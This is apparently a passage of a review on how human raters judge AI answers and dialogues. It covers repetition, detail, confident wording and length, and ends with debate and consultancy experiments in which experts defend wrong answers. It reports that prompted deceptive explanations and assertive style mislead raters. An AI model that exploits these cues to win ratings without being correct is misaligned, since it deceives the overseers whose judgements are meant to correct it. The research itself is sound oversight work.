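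The evidence on warnings is less consistent. Jalbert and colleagues had 220 students read 36 trivia claims, and told about half of the students beforehand that half of the claims were false. Three to six days later, all of the students rated the old claims and 36 new ones. Across three such experiments, the effect of repetition was more than twice as large without the warning. A warning given only after the first reading had no detectable effect. But a meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between studies with and without warnings, whether the warning came before or after the first reading. They suggest that warnings added little because many of these studies also asked for truth ratings. The experiments are better evidence on whether a warning alone works, because their groups differed only in the warning, while the studies in a meta-analysis differ in many other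 ways.

Judging carefully at the end helps somewhat. In the first of their two experiments, Garcia-Marques and colleagues asked 113 students to rate statements on a seven-point scale. Some students were told to follow their first intuition and others to judge carefully, and some in each group also had to remember a string of letters. Repeated statements scored 1.45 points higher than new ones on average, and the gap was still 1.03 points for students who were both careful and undistracted. Neither care nor a lack of distraction reduced the effect on its own, so raters who work quickly through long transcripts are probably susceptible to it.

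Some raters will also be more susceptible than others. De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025), in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, collected 108,600 judgements in two experiments, each with five sessions over 33 days. They found that people differed substantially, and fairly stably over time, in how much repetition affected their judgements of truth. Averaging several raters' scores would even out these differences but would not remove the average bias.

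### Stories and added detail

Repetition concerns single claims, but someone rating a whole dialogue also has to judge how its claims fit together, much as a juror does with evidence. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors arrange the evidence into a story about what happened and then look for the verdict that best matches it. According to this "story model", jurors are more confident in a story that covers more of the evidence, is consistent, plausible and complete, and has no good rival.

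*Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1988) tested the model by changing only the order of the evidence in a murder case. Students heard each side's evidence either in story order, following the events, or in witness order, where each witness gave all their testimony at once, as in a real trial. 78% voted to convict when only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, compared with 31% when only the defence's was.

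Of these experiments, this one comes closest to varying coherence while keeping the content fixed, and its effect of 47 percentage points is very large. But that is the difference between the two extreme conditions, in which only one side's evidence was in story order. When both sides' evidence was in story order, 59% voted to convict, and when both sides' was in witness order, 63% did. The participants were also students who judged one case without deliberating, and there was no correct verdict to compare theirs with.

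Coherence should influence raters most when one dialogue has a connected story and the other doesn't. If both are equally coherent, the effects should roughly cancel out, even if both are wrong. Dialogue A has a complete story, in which a positive test leads to a likely illness, a specialist, treatment and time off work. Dialogue B breaks that story in its last answer, so it has only one turn to build another.

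Adding detail is one way to make a story more complete, but it also makes the story less probable. The probability that two claims are both true can never exceed the probability of either one:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

People often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had been concerned with discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second.

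Critics have replied that people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, or may not read "probable" in the mathematical sense. The first reply doesn't apply to another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, in which professional forecasters each saw only one of two scenarios. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The estimates averaged 0.14% for the first scenario and 0.47% for the second, although the second could not happen without the first. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the scenario easier to believe.

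Like the forecasters, a rater who scores one dialogue at a time never sees the shorter version. Suppose each of the five answers adds one claim, and each claim has a 95% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are true is then

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

Each added claim is another chance for error, so a rater should become less sure that the whole dialogue is true as it goes on. The conjunction experiments suggest that many raters will become more sure, especially when the new details seem to explain the earlier ones. Their added confidence can be justified if only a well-informed assistant could have supplied a detail, because the detail is then evidence that the assistant knows the subject. But a model can produce plausible details whether it is right or wrong.

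The conjunction fallacy is less common when people estimate counts instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked people about two groups of men in a health survey: those who had had a heart attack, and those who were over 55 and had had a heart attack. When they asked what percentage of the men were in each group, 65% of people gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25% did.

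### Explanations that seem deep

A rater may also feel that a dialogue has explained something when it has not. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied a related illusion in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out, step by step, how some of them worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying. The paper calls this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for procedures, such as making an international call, and for film plots, probably because people can more easily tell when they don't know those.

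Those participants overrated their own knowledge, not someone else's explanation. Applying the result to raters assumes that a rater who overestimates how well they follow an explanation will also overestimate how well they can judge it. If that is right, a rater who has read all ten turns of dialogue A will feel able to say why a positive test means a 90% chance of disease, and will become less confident when asked to write the reasoning down.

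Technical vocabulary can add to the impression of depth. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a bad one that merely restated the finding. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain areas in a way that added nothing to the logic. This irrelevant neuroscience made the explanations, especially the bad ones, more satisfying to members of the public and students in a neuroscience course, but not to experts. All three groups still preferred the good explanations to the bad ones.

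Mathematics can have the same effect. In *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two research abstracts. One abstract had an added sentence containing an equation unrelated to the research. On average, people rated an abstract more highly with the equation than without it, but those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not.

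These two experiments are the closest match for apparent deepening, since both added technical material that did nothing to support the claims. Their results suggest that terms such as "staging" and "sensitivity" will raise dialogue A's rating among raters from outside medicine and statistics, and by more than they would raise the rating of a sound answer. Specialists should be able to resist this effect. But the added material in both experiments was irrelevant, whereas A's treatment advice would be relevant if the 90% were right. Even specialists may therefore find the advice harder to dismiss, unless they go back to that figure.

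### First impressions and last words

A rater who gives a whole dialogue one score must combine many impressions. Through the halo effect, a strong impression of one quality can affect judgements of others. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed students one of two videos of the same lecturer, who spoke English with a foreign accent and answered questions either warmly or coldly. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students were unaware that how much they liked him had influenced these judgements.

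Repetition may also make a speaker seem more credible. Mattavelli, Brambilla and Unkelbach (2026), in *Repeating statements increases source credibility*, paired statements with different people and found that those who had made repeated statements seemed more credible. In their second experiment, with 65 participants, this advantage carried over to new statements from the same people. The carryover did not appear in the third, with 180 participants, when they had not initially rated the statements for truth. It appeared in the fourth and largest, with 435 participants, whatever the initial task was. If the effect is real, raters should be more inclined to believe whatever a consistent assistant says next. This would help both dialogues, because the assistant in B is just as consistent until its last answer, and it may even make that assistant's correction more believable.

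The order of good and bad impressions also matters. In *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946), Solomon Asch gave some people a list of traits that began with "intelligent" and "industrious" and ended with "stubborn" and "envious", and gave others the same list in reverse. People formed a better impression of the person described when the good traits came first. This is a primacy effect, where early information counts for more. The opposite, a recency effect, is also common.

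Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, reviewed earlier experiments to find out when early items influence opinion more (primacy) and when later items do (recency). When people revised their opinion after every item, recency was usual. When they gave only one judgement at the end, primacy was common with short series of simple items, and recency was common when the items were more complex. Long series tended to produce primacy, perhaps because people tire or stop revising their opinion.

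For dialogue B, recency would favour the correction and primacy the original error. A rater who scores each answer as it arrives should therefore be more open to the correction than expected from repetition and the story model. It is unclear which effect to expect in a single rating at the end, because ten turns of medical advice are both complex and long. The result may depend largely on whether the rater takes the last answer as new evidence about the disease or as evidence that the assistant is unreliable.

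## What raters miss in single answers

Several experiments have tested predictions like these on people judging AI-written text. In the best-controlled ones, participants judge each answer on its own, so coherence between the turns of a dialogue can't affect their judgments. These experiments used models ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. Current models make fewer mistakes, so the error rates below are dated, but the experiments still indicate which mistakes people overlook and what distracts them.

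### The weight of a factual error

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected 900 responses to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of the responses, and people wrote the rest. One group of crowdworkers scored each response from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked each response for ten kinds of error and was told to verify facts on Wikipedia or Google.

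A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the first group's scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered them most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered them much less.

In the lens model's terms, factual errors had a low weight, whether raters missed them or did not mind them. The labels are also noisy, which makes the estimated weight smaller than the true one. The second group agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals).

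The people who marked errors also gave overall scores, and almost every kind of error correlated more strongly with their scores than with the first group's. Some of this difference must come from the same person making both judgements. But it also fits Brashier and colleagues' finding that people who rate truth first are harder to mislead later.

As an attention check in the same study, Hosking and colleagues placed some responses under the wrong requests, so that a summary of one article might appear below another article. Crowdworkers correctly rated the misplaced response lower than the one beside it over 97% of the time. However, they also marked misplaced responses more often as factually wrong and as self-contradictory, even though moving a text cannot change its facts or its consistency. The instructions had asked them to judge facts regardless of the request.

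This check varied how well a response fitted the previous turn without changing its accuracy. The mismatch was extreme, since the response had nothing to do with the request. The result suggests that raters doubt the facts in an answer that doesn't fit, perhaps because of the halo effect. It doesn't show whether raters are more likely to believe an on-topic answer when it fits smoothly.

### Assertive wording

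In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions about style and collected 1,500 responses. Some instructions asked for cautious or assertive answers, and others for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the researchers carefully marked a sample of 300 responses themselves. The table shows the share of responses, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

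| Requested style | Crowdworkers' labels | Researchers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers missed most errors in every style except the cautious one. The error rate they reported was 57% of the researchers' rate for cautious responses, 21% for default ones and 9% for assertive ones. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers' labels would conclude that the assertive style was the most accurate and the cautious style the least. The researchers' labels ranked the cautious style first and the assertive style close to last.

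Sampling error could account for part of that reversal. With about 60 responses per style, the researchers' figures amount to roughly six wrong cautious responses and 14 wrong assertive ones. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong, and the researchers knew what they expected to find. These doubts mainly affect the estimates of each style's true accuracy. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% for the assertive style is too wide for chance to explain.

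One possible reason for the gap is that the crowdworkers had little time to look anything up. They earned 60 pence for checking a pair of responses, and the median rate was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two texts.

Complex language did less harm. The crowdworkers' error rates were almost the same for simple and complex responses, and the researchers found somewhat fewer errors in the complex ones. This experiment therefore gives little support to the prediction that technical wording hides mistakes. However, that prediction is based on texts with irrelevant neuroscience and equations added, whereas these models were answering the question in a different register.

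Hosking and colleagues had separate groups of people rate the quality and style of answers, and found that quality scores correlated at 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. They note that the direction of influence is unclear, because a good answer may simply come across as more assertive. In a better test, they instructed models to be assertive or cautious. Asking for assertiveness raised quality scores only slightly, while asking for caution produced the lowest scores of all, which suggests that raters penalise hedging more than they reward confidence.

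Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied confident wording more directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They recruited 301 people, who each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o.

In the first part, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, their estimates were higher for the right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers were higher for the right one 75–78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained usable information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the reader.

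Participants also overestimated how often the models were right, partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o answered 63% of the selected trivia questions correctly, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from, and participants could hardly have known about this selection.

In the second part, 179 other people read nine types of explanation, which combined three levels of stated certainty ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure") with three lengths. Each question appeared about equally often with each type, so the wording did not indicate whether the answer was right. Participants' estimates still rose clearly with each step in stated certainty.

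People had reason to rely on stated certainty, which is a useful cue when it matches the model's internal probability. When Steyvers and colleagues repeated the analysis using only such cases, with cut-offs they had tuned to the data, the share of pairs in which the right answer got the higher estimate rose to 65–69%. Training models to sound sure regardless of that probability is dangerous because people will go on giving the cue the same weight.

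### Length and the presence of an explanation

The answers in that experiment came in three lengths. Bare answers were about nine words long, short explanations had medians of 24 to 34 words, and long explanations had medians of 64 to 115. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare ones, and most confident when the explanation was long.

Steyvers and colleagues found that participants who read some 100 extra words of explanation became more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They report Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. For confidence, the factor was 25 for long explanations over short ones and more than 100 for short ones over bare answers. These factors measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. The figures for telling right answers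 from wrong ones were 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 favours no difference by about four to one.

A longer explanation gives more reasons as well as more words, so the experiment does not show which raised confidence. The distinction hardly matters to a rater, since neither helped. Hosking and colleagues also found that quality scores rose with length until responses became repetitive.

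Two studies from May 2026 tested whether explanations improve decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people make 20 decisions each, such as judging whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the case and a prediction from GPT-4o. A quarter saw nothing else, and the others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

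The explanations didn't meaningfully change accuracy or substantially affect calibration, which is how well participants' confidence tracked whether they were right. They did make people follow the prediction more often. The increase was statistically significant only for the neutral style, and extreme persuasion seemed to work less well than mild persuasion. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong.

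This result seems to conflict with the effect of length on confidence because the two studies measured different things. Steyvers and colleagues measured how much people trusted the model's answer, while Marusich and colleagues measured how sure people were of their own decision. Both found that explanations did not help people separate right answers from wrong ones. Participants in the 2026 study also had advantages that few raters have. They could reason from the facts in the table, and they learned after every decision whether they had been right.

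The other study, *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion from 2,730 judgements, but language models made all of them, standing in for human readers. The models assessed forecasts of a household's electricity use. Well-written explanations did not improve accuracy in any of five experiments, and when the input data were abnormal, they made the models worse at flagging unreliable forecasts. Lukassen and colleagues also argue that the mere presence of text inflates confidence, but in their first experiment the explanation did not raise confidence significantly more than the same information presented as figures.

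### When the explanation supports a wrong answer

Average accuracy can hide how well people do when a model is wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to decide whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. One group of 16 saw only the claims. The other four groups of 16 each had a different kind of help: passages from Wikipedia, a verdict with an explanation from GPT-3.5, both, or a pair of explanations arguing for and against the claim. The table shows each group's accuracy, split by whether the model's verdict was right.

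| Help available | Accuracy when the verdict was right | Accuracy when the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with an explanation and 73% with passages, and the explanation took one minute to read instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, people accepted it about 65% of the time and would have done better with no help.

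Si and colleagues' model was right 78% of the time. Suppose a better model is right 95% of the time and people's accuracy in each column stays the same. With explanations they would then be right in

0.95 × 87% + 0.05 × 35% ≈ 84%

of cases, compared with about 78% for people who read the passages. Trusting the explanation becomes a better policy on average, while the remaining mistakes are as hard to catch as before. A rater's label matters most on exactly those mistakes, because they are what the training is supposed to correct.

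An MIT experiment separated the effect of an explanation from that of a bare verdict. Nearly 600 people judged true and false news headlines, received feedback from an AI and could then revise their judgement (MIT Media Lab, *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation*, 2025). *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account, gives the numbers. "Deceptive" here means that the researchers had prompted GPT-3 to argue for the wrong verdict.

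On a five-point scale, a wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation shifted belief by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points in the same directions, so most of the total effect came from the verdict.

People also changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones. Danry and colleagues suggest this is because false explanations are more novel and emotional. Another possible reason is that many participants already leaned towards the truth, so they had less room to change their ratings when the AI agreed with them. Length and reading level are unlikely to explain the difference, because neither differed significantly between the two kinds of explanation.

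In one study, participants who said they knew more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation. Steyvers and colleagues found that people who rated their expertise highly were no better at judging the model's answers. Neither study tested participants' actual expertise.

Later work with GPT-4o found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with one answer from a fictional AI system. When the answer came without sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 67% to 78% and of wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Acceptance of wrong answers started high because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

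When shown without an explanation, links to sources raised acceptance of right answers to 73% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones to 68%, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link.

The explanations also made people less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question. For a wrong answer without sources, 65% of participants said they probably would if it had no explanation, compared with 28% if it had one. These were only stated intentions, because participants could not continue the conversation. Even so, an explanation that satisfies users may keep them from asking the question that would have exposed the mistake.

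### Contradictions within an answer

The results most relevant to coherence come from answers that contradict themselves. Kim and colleagues found that three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent. One placed more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but its figures were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, or roughly half. Participants accepted 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations and 69.7% of those with inconsistent ones.

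The difference of 13.6 percentage points is the best available estimate of what consistency does for a wrong answer, but the evidence for it is weak. Kim and colleagues did not create the contradictions but found them in three answers, and those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so in this experiment a contradiction was a perfect sign of error, and participants would have been right to give it far more weight than they did. The data cannot show whether participants would also have marked down a right answer for contradicting itself, as could happen with dialogue B.

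Si and colleagues asked participants how they had reached each decision. Among those who judged a claim correctly despite a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that the explanation contradicted itself (40.7%). One true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. The model called it false but then gave the same two facts. A participant remarked that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

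Danry and colleagues looked at a subtler fault, logical invalidity. Some of their explanations would not support the verdict even if every word were true. These invalid explanations were less effective at making people believe false headlines, with a coefficient of −0.35 on the five-point scale. For true headlines, the effect was similar in size but not statistically significant.

In all three experiments, people had some success with faults they could find by reading the answer alone. If a model stops contradicting itself but still makes mistakes, people lose that clue to its mistakes. The loss might be small. In Kim and colleagues' data, participants accepted about 80% of all wrong answers with explanations, and would have accepted 83% if every explanation had been as convincing as the consistent ones.

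### Repeated rounds of rating

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluators relied increasingly on surface cues across three rounds of rating, held in different months. The team put every question to the chatbot in a new chat, so the finding is about single answers rather than long conversations.

The study also cannot show that repeated rating caused the change. The first round had ten questions about news and cultural events, the second had seven everyday problems, and the third had six questions designed to mislead the chatbots. The rating forms changed as well, from five-point scales to a yes-or-no list of errors. The study had only three evaluators and two analysts, all members of the research team, and no comparison group.

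The study is still useful as a set of cases. On a question about bus passengers' rights, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat 386, but the longer answer was not correspondingly better. Evaluators tended to reward length and the number of references, even when the links were irrelevant or broken. They also mixed up the criteria, for example by marking an answer down for correctness when their comments were about its depth. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' attention check had made a similar mistake, but these evaluators were academics who knew the study's purpose.

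All the evaluators also missed a contradiction that they could have spotted without outside knowledge. Gemini correctly said that a UNESCO charter named in one question did not exist, but then listed changes in UNESCO's approach as if there were something to compare. Raters do not reliably notice when parts of an answer contradict each other, even if such contradictions are among the easier faults to find.

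### Which cues are shown to mislead

Assertive wording is a misleading cue because it sways judgements independently of correctness. Steyvers and colleagues varied the certainty expressed in the same set of answers, and Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers overlooked more errors in assertive text. Length is also a misleading cue, at least for how confident people are in an answer.

Existing studies do not yet establish that coherence misleads raters. The test with misplaced responses compared only normal answers with absurd ones. In Kim and colleagues' study, the contradictions were accidental and appeared only in wrong answers. Still, both results point in the expected direction, and it would be surprising if consistency had no effect on people who cannot check the facts.

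Applying these experiments to dialogues A and B requires a further inference. In the experiments, the model contradicted itself without acknowledging it, whereas the assistant in B says that its earlier figure was wrong and explains why. A rater could see this correction as the same kind of fault or as a sign of care. Experiments on single answers cannot show which, because a single answer has no earlier turn to correct.

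## What raters reward when they judge whole dialogues

Rating whole conversations is closer to the task of choosing between dialogues A and B. But most studies that collect such ratings are about small talk with chatbots, and their raters rarely had to judge whether a claim was true. A few experiments do use problems with known answers, and have a person question an advocate who may be defending a wrong answer.

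### The questions that raters answer

The eleven qualities in *FineD-Eval* come from a questionnaire that *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) used to build a dataset called FED. FED covers 124 conversations: 40 between a person and Google's chatbot Meena, 44 between a person and the chatbot Mitsuku, and 40 between two people. Five crowdworkers read each conversation and said whether the system was coherent, consistent, diverse, likeable, flexible, informative and inquisitive, and whether it recovered from its errors, discussed topics in depth and seemed to understand the user. For the eleventh quality, they rated their overall impression from 1 to 5.

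The workers also judged three single replies from each conversation. One question asked whether the reply was correct "or was there a misunderstanding of the conversation", so a false but relevant reply would pass.

Mehri, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9*, asked crowdworkers the same eleven questions for a research competition. The organisers recruited volunteers through Facebook adverts to chat with 11 systems, and three crowdworkers then rated each dialogue. In the published extracts, the winning system told a user who ran a construction company that it had worked in construction too. It told another user that it had just made coffee and had played the clarinet in high school. A computer program can't have done any of this, yet the organisers describe its replies as "very relevant and engaging".

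That is a reasonable verdict for small talk. Nobody was going to act on a chatbot's claim to have played the clarinet, and a chatbot that plays along is probably better company than one that refuses. In *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, Finch and Choi (2020) surveyed 20 papers, found 21 names for the qualities that people had rated, and merged most of them into eight. They dropped "correctness", which two of the papers had defined as accuracy about the real world, because it seemed useful only for systems meant to present facts.

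That reason doesn't hold when people use an assistant for advice or analysis, because then they want the conversation mainly for its claims. Dialogue A could avoid losing marks even on error recovery, because a rater who saw no error could mark that question as not applicable, as FED's raters did 25% of the time. The informativeness question seems closest to being about content, but it doesn't cover whether the information is true. In the FED ratings, *FineD-Eval* found a correlation of 0.84 between informativeness and topic depth, so dialogues that seemed deep usually seemed informative too.

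### What predicts the overall rating

Mehri and Eskenazi used a regression to estimate how much each quality contributed to the overall rating, and converted the weights into percentage shares. Likeability had the largest share, at 12.0%, followed by understanding (11.0%), coherence (10.9%) and topic depth (10.5%). Consistency had the smallest, at 7.9%. The shares look nearly equal partly because softmax, the function used for the conversion, gives a share even to a quality with no effect. Taken individually, coherence, likeability and topic depth each correlated with the overall rating at above 0.75.

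The true weight of consistency may be higher than its low figure, because raters agreed less about consistency than about any other quality in whole dialogues (0.56, compared with more than 0.75 for each of the others). Dialogue B, whose correction contradicts its own earlier answers, could therefore be rated lower than that figure would suggest.

A larger problem is that the same worker supplied all eleven answers, so some of these links may come from the halo effect. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, avoided this by having one group rate the conversations and another describe what happened in them. In the study, 46 undergraduates held 400 conversations with four chatbots, averaging 30.3 turns, and rated the quality of each. Trained annotators then used a method called ABC-Eval to mark which of 16 behaviours each chatbot turn showed. The behaviours included self-contradiction,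 irrelevance, ignoring the user and lack of empathy. Two others were errors about the world, namely contradicting common sense and getting encyclopaedic or expert knowledge wrong.

Finch and colleagues tested how well the frequency of each behaviour predicted the students' ratings. Self-contradiction, irrelevance and a lack of empathy were substantially related to the ratings. The chatbots' use of knowledge, whether accurate or not, was "an overall poor predictor of quality", but mistakes about common sense were among the strongest predictors.

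One explanation for the weak result on factual errors is that they were rare. The chatbot Blender2 made them in fewer than 1% of its turns. With about 15 chatbot turns per conversation, they appeared in at most about one of its conversations in seven, too few to explain much of the variation in ratings. However, Finch and colleagues could statistically distinguish all six pairs of the four chatbots by their rates of factual error, but only two pairs by their rates of commonsense error. So factual accuracy did vary between chatbots, but the students' ratings did not follow it closely.

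Raters may have responded differently to the two kinds of error because one is easier to notice. Anyone can tell that a reply violates common sense, but to catch an encyclopaedic error, a rater has to know the fact or look it up. Alternatively, the students may have noticed the factual errors but not minded them because they were only chatting. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, and it would be risky to assume that the same people would be as forgiving of a doctor's chatbot.

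Outside raters working at the usual speed have little chance to check facts. In the same study, annotators took a median of 2.8 minutes to rate a whole dialogue on eight qualities. Marking the final set of ABC-Eval behaviours took 15.2 minutes.

In an earlier study, Finch and Choi also found higher relevance in conversations that users rated higher, though this evidence is weaker. They took 100 conversations from the Alexa Prize, a chatbot competition, with 20 for each overall user rating from 1 to 5. One of the two researchers then rated the conversations overall and on seven qualities. Average relevance rose from 2.20 in the conversations users had rated lowest to 3.30 in those they had rated highest. Proactivity, which means moving the conversation on to new topics without disrupting it, rose from 1.95 to 2.85.

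The pattern was clearer when Finch and Choi used the researcher's overall ratings, but in that case the same person had made both judgements. The researcher and the users barely agreed about overall quality (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The study also provides no useful evidence about consistency, because its chatbot used curated replies and hardly ever contradicted itself.

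In the DSTC9 competition, systems that had longer conversations were rated higher, with a correlation of 0.94 between a system's average number of turns and its rank. Mehri and colleagues conclude that users talk longer to a better system, which is plausible because the users were unpaid and could leave at any time. But the crowdworkers who rated the dialogues could see how long they were, so length may also have influenced the ratings directly. The three best systems each used a second model to rank possible replies and remove irrelevant or incoherent ones, so the winning teams were already selecting for coherence. It is unclear how much this filtering helped, because the systems were already strong language models without it.

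### Judging each turn or the whole conversation

In the FED ratings, whether Meena or human speakers scored higher depended on the rating format. When the crowdworkers judged single replies, they gave Meena an average of 4.19 and human speakers 3.85. When the same workers judged whole conversations, they gave the humans 4.60 and Meena 4.11.

Coherence explains little of that reversal, because humans (2.94) and Meena (2.88) both scored close to the maximum of 3. The gap in topic depth was much larger, at 2.78 for humans and 2.28 for Meena. If raters find most systems coherent, a developer who wants higher whole-dialogue scores may gain more from making dialogues seem deep than from making them more coherent. That would be a good incentive if raters could tell real depth from apparent depth, but they don't have to make that distinction to answer the FED question.

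Smith and colleagues compared the rating formats using BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook, and three variants of it. One variant had no training on conversations, so its replies often made less sense in context. Crowdworkers who judged each reply during their own chat preferred regular BlenderBot to this variant 82% of the time after the first turn, and found it more human 84% of the time. Those who compared finished dialogues preferred it 70% of the time and found it more human 54% of the time, close to chance.

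So a nonsensical reply that is obvious when it arrives can be easy to overlook in a finished transcript. This may be partly because the people who judged each reply had taken part in the conversation, while those who judged the whole dialogue had not. Whatever the reason, reading the whole dialogue did not make these raters better at noticing that its parts did not fit together.

Another variant was identical to regular BlenderBot except that it didn't have to write at least 20 tokens per reply. Raters who compared whole dialogues preferred regular BlenderBot, with its longer replies, 77% of the time and found it more interesting 85% of the time. Their written reasons often included words such as "information" and "detailed". A minimum length gives a model no new knowledge, so this is fairly direct evidence that length influences ratings of whole dialogues, as it does ratings of single answers.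 Length had less influence when people scored one dialogue at a time. Smith and colleagues estimate from those scores that the longer version would have won 58% of comparisons on preference and 65% on interest.

Their data also provide weak evidence in favour of dialogue B. When raters scored each turn and then the whole conversation, scores for later turns better predicted the overall score, which suggests a recency effect. A correction in the last answer might therefore count for more than one in the middle. However, these conversations had only 12 turns, and no rater had to judge whether a correction was right.

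### Questioning an advocate who may be wrong

To test whether people can detect a wrong answer over several turns, researchers need questions with known answers and judges who cannot look them up. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science-fiction stories. An expert had read the story, while the judge started with only the question and two possible answers. In "consultancy", the judge questioned a single expert, who had to defend an assigned answer that had a 50% chance of being wrong. The expert could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to stop.

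Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a "worst-case variant" of RLHF. In both, someone who knows less than the expert has to judge how good its answers are. Consultancy is harsher in that the expert deliberately defends a falsehood half of the time. But its judges had advantages over ordinary raters: they knew the expert might be lying, they could demand quotations, and they competed on a leaderboard for accuracy.

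The comparison was with debate, in which two experts defended opposite answers in front of the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, later ran a similar experiment with GPT-4-Turbo as the expert. The table shows how often human judges chose the right answer, with the first two rows from Michael and colleagues and the third from Khan and colleagues.

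| Expert | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled human debaters | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, selected for persuasiveness | 78% | 88% |

In Khan and colleagues' study, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, so talking to a consultant helped on average. That average includes the half of cases in which the consultant defended the truth. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judges 40% of the time. Khan and colleagues likewise found that consultants with the wrong answer were responsible for the judges' low accuracy.

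Confidence was a further problem. Michael and colleagues measured how much judges learned in bits, where going from 50% to certainty about the right answer is worth one bit. Judges gained 0.09 bits per round from human debates but only 0.01 from human consultancies. This seems hard to square with being right 74% of the time, but the measure penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a judge always starts at 50%, ends 95% sure of one answer, and is right 74% of the time. A right verdict gains 0.93 bits and a wrong one loses 3.32, so the average is

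0.74 × 0.93 − 0.26 × 3.32 ≈ −0.18

This judge is usually right but would have scored better by staying at 50%. The real judges were not all so extreme, but they were overconfident in human consultancies. In human debates, they tended to be underconfident except when they were nearly certain.

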